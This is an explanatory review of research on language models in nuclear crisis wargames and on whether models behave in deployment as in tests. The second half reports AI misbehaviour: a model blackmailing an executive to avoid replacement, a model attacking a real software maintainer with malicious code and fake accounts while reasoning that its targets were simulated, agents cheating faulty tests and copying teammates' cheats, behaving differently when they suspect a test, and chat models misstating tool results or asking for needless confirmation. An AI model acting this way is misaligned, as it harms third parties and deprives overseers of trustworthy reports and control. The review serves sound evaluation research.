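*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely known study of language models in crisis games. Five models led invented nations and could negotiate, trade, attack or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

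In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China crisis scenario with no nuclear options. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The Decoder reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both studies, later said that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay" and that nobody really knew why.

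In February 2026, Payne published a much more elaborate game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs, with each player leading an invented nuclear power loosely based on the United States or the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously. They chose from a fixed menu of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The program gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. Any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moved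 it one to three steps up the menu, and the opponent could not tell that it was an accident.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, or 20 of 21. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons in 40 turns of play. In 76% of the games, at least one side reached the level of threatening the enemy's cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases, accidents escalated lesser attacks or threats by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight concessions available.

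King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applied the percentage to signalling, although at least one side signalled in every game. The figure for nuclear use may be too high, because Payne defines it as any action that scores 450 or more. A limited nuclear strike scores 450, but a threat to destroy cities scores 850, so a side that only made the threat would seem to count as having used nuclear weapons. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and could turn the deployment of tactical weapons into a strike. The models plainly chose to strike in some games, but they may have done so in fewer than 20.

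### How deadlines reversed the results

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the model that held more territory at that point won. Each model's games against the other two ended as follows.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
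| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 lost all three of its games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one. When there was no deadline, it usually signalled and exercised restraint, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. When it was losing and time was running out, it turned to nuclear weapons because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Its opponents were relying on its earlier behaviour and were often unprepared.

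By Payne's measure, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its five games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Even with so few games, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the nine games with nuclear use had been spread at random over the 13, they would have included all eight deadline games less than 1% of the time.

It is less clear that the deadline was responsible. Payne used different scenarios for the games with and without deadlines, and acknowledges that the effects of scenario and deadline cannot be fully separated. Two of the four deadline scenarios threatened the country or its government with destruction. One included the sentence "success requires decisive nuclear action", and obeying it is not good evidence of a warlike character. The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from a contest over mineral deposits, in which GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons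 even though national survival was not at stake. Payne also mentions early runs of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 held back. Playing every scenario both with and without a deadline would settle the question.

Whatever caused it, the reversal is the study's most useful result for anyone testing models, because a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 passive. If the model has a characteristic strategy, any description of it must include how the model reacts to different situations.

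### What the game rewarded

Payne's rules, like those of the mathematicians' game at RAND, favored the side that hit harder. Each turn, the player who chose the higher-scoring action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two scores. A lead of five points won the game outright. Threats against cities had only a limited effect until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so a player who wanted such threats to have more effect had a reason to use one.

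The game did not reward peace. If both sides withdrew to their starting positions, neither gained territory and the game went on. A player who made a concession gave up ground without any prospect of a settlement in return, so it is not very surprising that no model made one, although Payne found this puzzling and somewhat alarming.

The instructions may also have encouraged escalation. A model that planned to act below the level it predicted for its opponent had to explain why this was "strategically optimal", while one that planned to match or exceed that level only had to explain why it accepted the risk. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and fond of bravado, so Gemini was partly repeating it when it wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool.

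Still, the rules and instructions can't fully explain how the models played, because all three had the same ones and behaved differently. Claude threatened cities repeatedly but never began an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model, even though it could have done better by escalating. The models took turns leading each country, and Payne found that their styles did not depend on which country they led.

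### Training texts or the game's objective

Panda and Reddie think models escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy concern threats, commitment and resolve, and much less has been published about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and they express their doubts in private discussions that seldom become training data.

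This is plausible, but Panda and Reddie offer no test of it. It also has difficulty with GPT-5.2, which presumably read much the same literature as its rivals and yet was restrained in open-ended games. Payne suggests that the restraint comes from later training, in which developers reward answers that human raters prefer. In his view this sets a high threshold for escalation, which a looming defeat can overcome. (Panda and Reddie describe him as suggesting that such training makes models escalate, which is nearly the reverse.)

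League and Dawson instead suspect that the game's design leads models to use nuclear weapons. They placed two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a border dispute and let the models set their own goals. The countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In a second version, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

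They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their models had no assigned goals at first and could write any move they liked. The changes were also introduced in order, so if Red kept its new weapons in the third version, the objective may have mattered only in combination with them.

Both explanations could be correct. An order to win may determine whether a model tries to coerce its opponent, and the text it was trained on may determine how. People given the same order might also escalate, or they might look for a bargain that met most of Red's demands.

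### Separating the explanations

League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with a single model and scenario, varying the objective and whether the model chooses from a menu or writes its own moves. They would test other models later, but including several from the start would show whether the objective has the same effect on all of them.

Two objectives, two action formats and four models make 16 combinations. Running each one 25 times would take 400 games. Comparing two groups of 25 games gives a good chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 20% to 60%. The country, weapons, deadline and rules for deciding who gains would stay the same throughout. Simple versions of three explanations predict different results.

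| If nuclear use depends on | Own goals, free moves | Own goals, menu | Told to win, free moves | Told to win, menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The objective** | Low | Low | High | High |
| **The menu** | Low | High | Low | High |
| **A general tendency of models** | High | High | High | High |

League and Dawson's results belong in the first column, where they found low use, and the third, where they found high use. Payne's belong roughly in the last. Taken at face value, the results favour the objective as the explanation, but a handful of games under different rules cannot settle the question. If some models escalated under every condition and others under none, researchers would have to look at how developers had trained the models.

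Even if the objective had a clear effect, the training texts could also have influenced play, because every model in the experiment would have been trained on them. To test for that influence, researchers could further train some copies of one model on accounts of coercion and others on accounts of compromise, then have all of them play with the same objective. They could also have people play a smaller number of the same games. If people who were told to win used nuclear weapons as often as the models did, there would be little reason to attribute the models' behavior to anything peculiar to models.

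A similar design could have helped explain why RAND's two political games had opposite nuclear outcomes, but it would have taken too much of the players' time. Models make such experiments practical, though League and Dawson point out that running one model many times does not remove its bias. They compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

### A benchmark without a game to win

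In December 2026, the company Scale AI and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, released a large test of how models answer questions about nuclear policy. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, varying the wording and the country making the decision. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

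In 76 of the scenarios, the model had to recommend how far a nuclear-armed country should escalate a crisis. It could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers. Nuclear threats were far more common. Together, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up from 8% of answers for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM.

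GPT-5.2 was tested in both this benchmark and Payne's games. Payne concluded that the nuclear taboo did not restrain his models, while Jensen and colleagues consider their results consistent with the taboo. The benchmark used a fixed menu, so a menu alone does not seem to make GPT-5.2 use nuclear weapons. The benchmark also had no opponent to defeat and no territory to win, so its results fit League and Dawson's explanation. But a single question differs from a game of up to 40 turns in many other ways. For example, a model may need several rounds of losses before it chooses a nuclear strike.

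The answers were also unstable. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases some of the five recommended a nuclear option while others recommended a non-nuclear one. A single answer can therefore be very misleading, and even five can miss a nuclear recommendation. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five on a particular question, all five answers will be non-nuclear about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

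The models' answers depended more on which country was making the decision than on the wording. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three models. Jensen and colleagues decline to call the difference between countries a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample of answers about China, a quarter mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

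A model playing China may be predicting what China would do rather than recommending what China should do. RAND gave its Soviet team the first task and its American team the second, and a researcher needs to know which one a model is doing. If a model playing North Korea often makes nuclear threats, that might reflect how it predicts North Korea would behave, or how readily it would recommend such threats to a North Korean official.

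Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. This may be partly because the models could only choose to cooperate or refuse. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions.

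Military officers reviewed some of the scenarios and judged all of those they reviewed valid. This supports the view that the questions are realistic, but it doesn't show that a model would give the same advice in an actual crisis. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they could not say whether 8% or 23% is high. They recommend asking experts the same questions. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) warns against reading the results as a ranking of which models are fit to support nuclear decisions.

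### Using the results for policy

Payne thinks simulations with models could become a powerful tool for studying crises, provided researchers first learn where models reason like people and where they do not. He suggests using them to examine alliances, deterrence and the spread of nuclear weapons. Models could play thousands of games, far more than anyone could organise with officials.

The games are hard to check against real events because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with game theory, past crises and human players. All three comparisons would help, but game theory often fails to predict what people do, and models may reproduce the past crises from their training data. Comparison with human players would show whether models play as people do in games, but not whether either would act like leaders in office.

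Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that models will ever replace human players in professional games. People bring grudges, forget things and care about survival, while a model looks for the best way to reach its assigned goal. Experiments can explore some of these differences. Payne's program, for instance, made the models' memories of most earlier moves fade but kept those of major betrayals for longer. Cohen's stronger point is that professional games are mainly about how people reach decisions. A model could produce the same outcome as human players but reach its decisions differently.

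Panda and Reddie suggest using models to help run games for human players by writing scenarios, anticipating players' questions, assisting referees and searching transcripts for patterns. This avoids assuming that models make decisions the way people do. The models would still influence the game, however, and the SIGMA games showed how much can depend on the referees. If a model that tends to predict escalation writes the news between moves, players may face a more dangerous crisis than they would have created themselves.

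A game between models can still suggest a possibility that analysts have missed, which was Schelling's main reason for gaming. Analysts can judge that possibility on its merits, whether a person or a model suggested it. Levine's worry also applies because Payne's models produced about 780,000 words of fluent reasoning, and an official who reads even a little of it may start to think the crisis is likely.

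Results about models also go out of date quickly, and developers have already replaced the ones Payne tested. League and Dawson want to store copies of models locally so that an update cannot change the player during a study. They acknowledge that this would keep researchers from studying the most advanced commercial models, which may be the ones officials consult.

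## Whether AI models act in use as they do in test scenarios, 2025 and 2026

Developers test models before release in invented situations, such as an office where the model handles the email. Like the nuclear crisis games, these tests show behavior in a scenario somebody wrote, but readers of the results usually want to know how the model will behave in deployment, when it does real work for real users. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, pointed out in 2025 that testing whether a model will misbehave is much harder than testing what it can do. Solving a problem in a test shows that a model can solve it, but a model may behave well in a test only because it is a test.

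### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It raises the same worry as demand characteristics with human subjects, but researchers have an extra source of evidence because many models write out their reasoning before they act.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured evaluation awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed a separate copy of the model the record of a finished task and asked whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Finally, they looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will monitor or grade the work.

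| Measure | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy classifies the record as a test | At least 98.9% | 5.4% |
| The reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| The reasoning contains metagaming | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The first measure shows that tests are easy to recognise, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model taking the test noticed those signs or acted differently because of them. The other two depend on what the model writes, so they can miss a suspicion it doesn't write down.

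The 5.4% of real conversations that looked like tests came largely from people trying the model out or asking for help with schoolwork. These false alarms matter because real conversations vastly outnumber tests. If one record in a thousand came from a test, about 98% of the records that the separate copy classified as tests would be real conversations. A model that behaved well only when it suspected a test would therefore also behave well with quite a few real users.

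### Blackmail in a scenario the model called real

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic examined whether a model acts differently when it suspects a test. The model managed email at an invented company, and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans, and in 86% when it had no such goal.

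Anthropic ran another version 500 times, adding a notice that the model was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should consider which before acting.

| What Claude Opus 4 stated | Runs | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario was real | 107 | 55.1% |
| It was an evaluation | 324 | 6.5% |
| Neither | 69 | Not given |

Anthropic did not choose in which runs the model would call the scenario real, so the results do not establish that the model blackmails because it believes nobody is testing it. The model's reasoning produced both the statement and the decision, and something earlier in that reasoning may have caused both. In one run the model might follow the plot closely and treat the replacement as an emergency. In another it might begin by noticing how conveniently the affair and the deadline coincide. The model would be more likely to call the scenario real and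 to blackmail in the first run, even if the statement had no effect on the decision. The same problem arises when pairs choose for themselves whether to talk before a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Anthropic also acknowledged that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, so we can't be sure that either statement expressed a belief.

The notice is better evidence, because Anthropic decided when to include it. Even if all 69 undecided runs ended in blackmail, the rate with the notice would be at most 30%, far below the 86% or 96% without it. Mentioning a possible test therefore seems to have changed the model's behavior a great deal. This doesn't isolate the effect of the model believing it was being tested, since the notice might also have made it more careful or reminded it that someone would read the result.

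Anthropic suggested that its tests might underestimate how often models would misbehave in less artificial situations. The tests might also overestimate it, because the researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make harmful behaviour more likely and had closed off most of the harmless ways for the model to protect its goals. Anthropic knew of no such misbehaviour in real use. The 96% rate shows that blackmail is possible, but does not estimate how often office assistants will attempt it.

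Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. But newer models may have learned about those tests from published accounts, so their better scores are weak evidence that they behave better elsewhere.

### Telling a model that its target is real

A fairer experiment would vary only the evidence that a situation is real. UK AISI ran an experiment close to this after one of its own tests affected people outside the test.

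In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who decides what code to accept. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

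Mythos 5 referred to the real people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Crisis gamers had worried instead that players would treat a simulated enemy differently from a real one.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, while another program imitated the responses to its actions, or asked it questions about the situation.

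With about four additions indicating that the target was real, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. Because the researchers selected the additions at random, this is much better evidence than the blackmail comparison.

An explicit instruction worked better. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

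Davison had noticed that RAND's players were more cautious in a game than in their writing, whereas Mythos 5 was more cautious in its answers than in its actions. A questionnaire would have poorly predicted how either behaved. Five of the six other models in this comparison also often attacked, despite having called the attack harmful when given the same information. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the question, however. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three of the seven models showed a clear gap.

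Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion because it lets the model finish the task. Mythos 5, for instance, inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 invalid arguments of this kind, and every one they found in the models' answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary confusion should have produced some mistakes in the other direction.

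Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar bias in four earlier incidents. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were connected. Their mistake is easier to excuse because the testers had misinformed them.

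In the 2025 experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it called the scenario a test, but Mythos 5 used the claim that its target was simulated as a reason to go ahead. A tester therefore can't dismiss an attack just because the model wrote that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise treating such conduct as important evidence.

The replays have weaknesses too. They began when Mythos 5 was already about to submit the code, so they don't show whether the same information would have stopped it earlier. The environment in the replays was also artificial, and Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it so often recognised this.

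### Low attack rates with different causes

Järviniemi and colleagues then wrote 100 simulated security exercises to learn whether the July attack was a one-off. They ran eight models through them and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why some stopped.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
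|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score, but making the same forecast for both would be unwise. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack somewhere easier.

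Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack itself, but it may have behaved well partly because it suspected a test. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test, though the question may have prompted the idea. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising when they are being tested.

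A model that suspects its surroundings are fake can instead behave worse in a test than it would in real use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, then 32% overestimates how often it would attack in real use. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

### Agents that see one another's work

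These tests examined one agent at a time, although companies increasingly deploy agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how seeing teammates' work affects agents. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents solved programming problems. One of the automatic tests of their code was faulty, so an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or accept that its code would fail.

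OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each agent's code and whether it was accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

An accurate rate of 7% may therefore still produce a bad forecast. Suppose a company deploys this model in teams of 16. If each agent has a 7% chance of cheating at first, the chance that at least one does is about 69% (1 − 0.93¹⁶). If the automatic check accepts that cheat, 94% of the agents who see it may follow, so we should expect about two thirds of agents across all teams to cheat in the next round. This calculation combines rates from different experiments and is only a rough illustration. The average also hides a split between teams where nearly everyone would cheat and teams where hardly anyone would,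 similar to the lock-in between pairs in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They may have taken it as a sign of what teammates considered acceptable, or it may have shown them how to pass. Both explanations are probably partly true, since agents copied the same cheat much more often when the record marked it as accepted.

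Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

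Seeing other agents' work did not affect every model. In 84 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 saw another agent's cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time.

Small changes in the instructions affected even agents working alone. When agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated before they had seen anyone else's work, compared with four of 68 team agents who were not told this. Vaid recommends that developers also test models with other agents' graded work in view, which seems sensible. But Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments the researcher supplied the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating starts and spreads in teams doing real work.

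### Forecasts checked after release

Unlike Cold War gamers, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had a large record of what their subjects did outside the test. They used it to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT, then counted how often it did.

They took real conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user message. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and they used the share of replies showing each behaviour to forecast how often it would occur after release. After GPT-5.4's release, the same grader examined about 700,000 real conversations with it. Here are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

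| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Assisting with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
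| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

These forecasts vary widely in accuracy. The rate of misstating tool results tripled between the two models, and Williams and colleagues predicted the new rate to within 5%. But they expected made-up facts to become less than half as common, when in fact they became more common, and their forecast for the calculator trick was too low by a factor of 21.

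Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, forecasts and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look better than they were, because some behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, and any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well with the results.

In a harder test, the method did not beat the assumption that nothing would change. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 scored better than the previous model's rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average, mainly because of the misses on made-up facts and the calculator trick. The forecasts did score better for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But nobody can know beforehand which rates will change, and an assumption of no change is bound to do badly on the ones that do.

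Replayed conversations predicted behaviour in real use better than OpenAI's conventional safety tests, which use prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Such prompts can reveal what a model might do, but they are a poor sample of what people ask it. Among behaviours covered by both methods, there were 13 large changes in real use over three releases. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of 12, and the difficult prompts predicted seven. For help with non-violent wrongdoing, the difficult prompts implied a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The replayed conversations gave 12.0, and the actual rate was 11.4.

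Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses and first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they revised the forecasts using an improved method, but before looking at the results. The figures above come from the revised forecasts. The original forecasts also did no better than assuming no change.

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations and compared them with its original replies. The model and the conversations were the same, so most of the difference had to come from the artificial surroundings, such as tools that worked slightly differently than in ChatGPT. These surroundings accounted for most of the largest errors. Without their effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Evaluation awareness was probably not a large source of error, because all three measures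 of it were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use.

The method has a serious weakness in detecting rare disasters. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The forecasts also covered single replies in ordinary chats, while Mythos 5 attacked the software project during a long, multi-step task. Williams and colleagues have begun to extend the method to such tasks, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Another model imitated the tools' responses, and a third tried to identify the real session in each pair of real and imitated sessions. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

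### A subject that researchers can rerun

When RAND's referees replayed a move, the players remembered the first attempt, but a model starts each run without such memories. Järviniemi and colleagues could therefore return Mythos 5 to the same moment repeatedly, changing only what it knew. A developer can also record what a model does for millions of users, whereas the economists in London observed one act per person. With models, researchers can thus measure external validity instead of arguing about it.

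The number may change, though. Claude Mythos 5 attempted the attack in 60% of the simulated exercises and its successor in 0.3%, so one model's rate would have been a very bad forecast of the other's. Even a single model's rates of misbehaviour vary from week to week. For the typical behaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, perhaps because users asked for different things or OpenAI altered the model's standing instructions. OpenAI made new estimates from recent conversations before it released GPT-5.5.

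Outside researchers can't easily repeat such checks, because the conversations belong to the developers. Williams and colleagues tried using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data.
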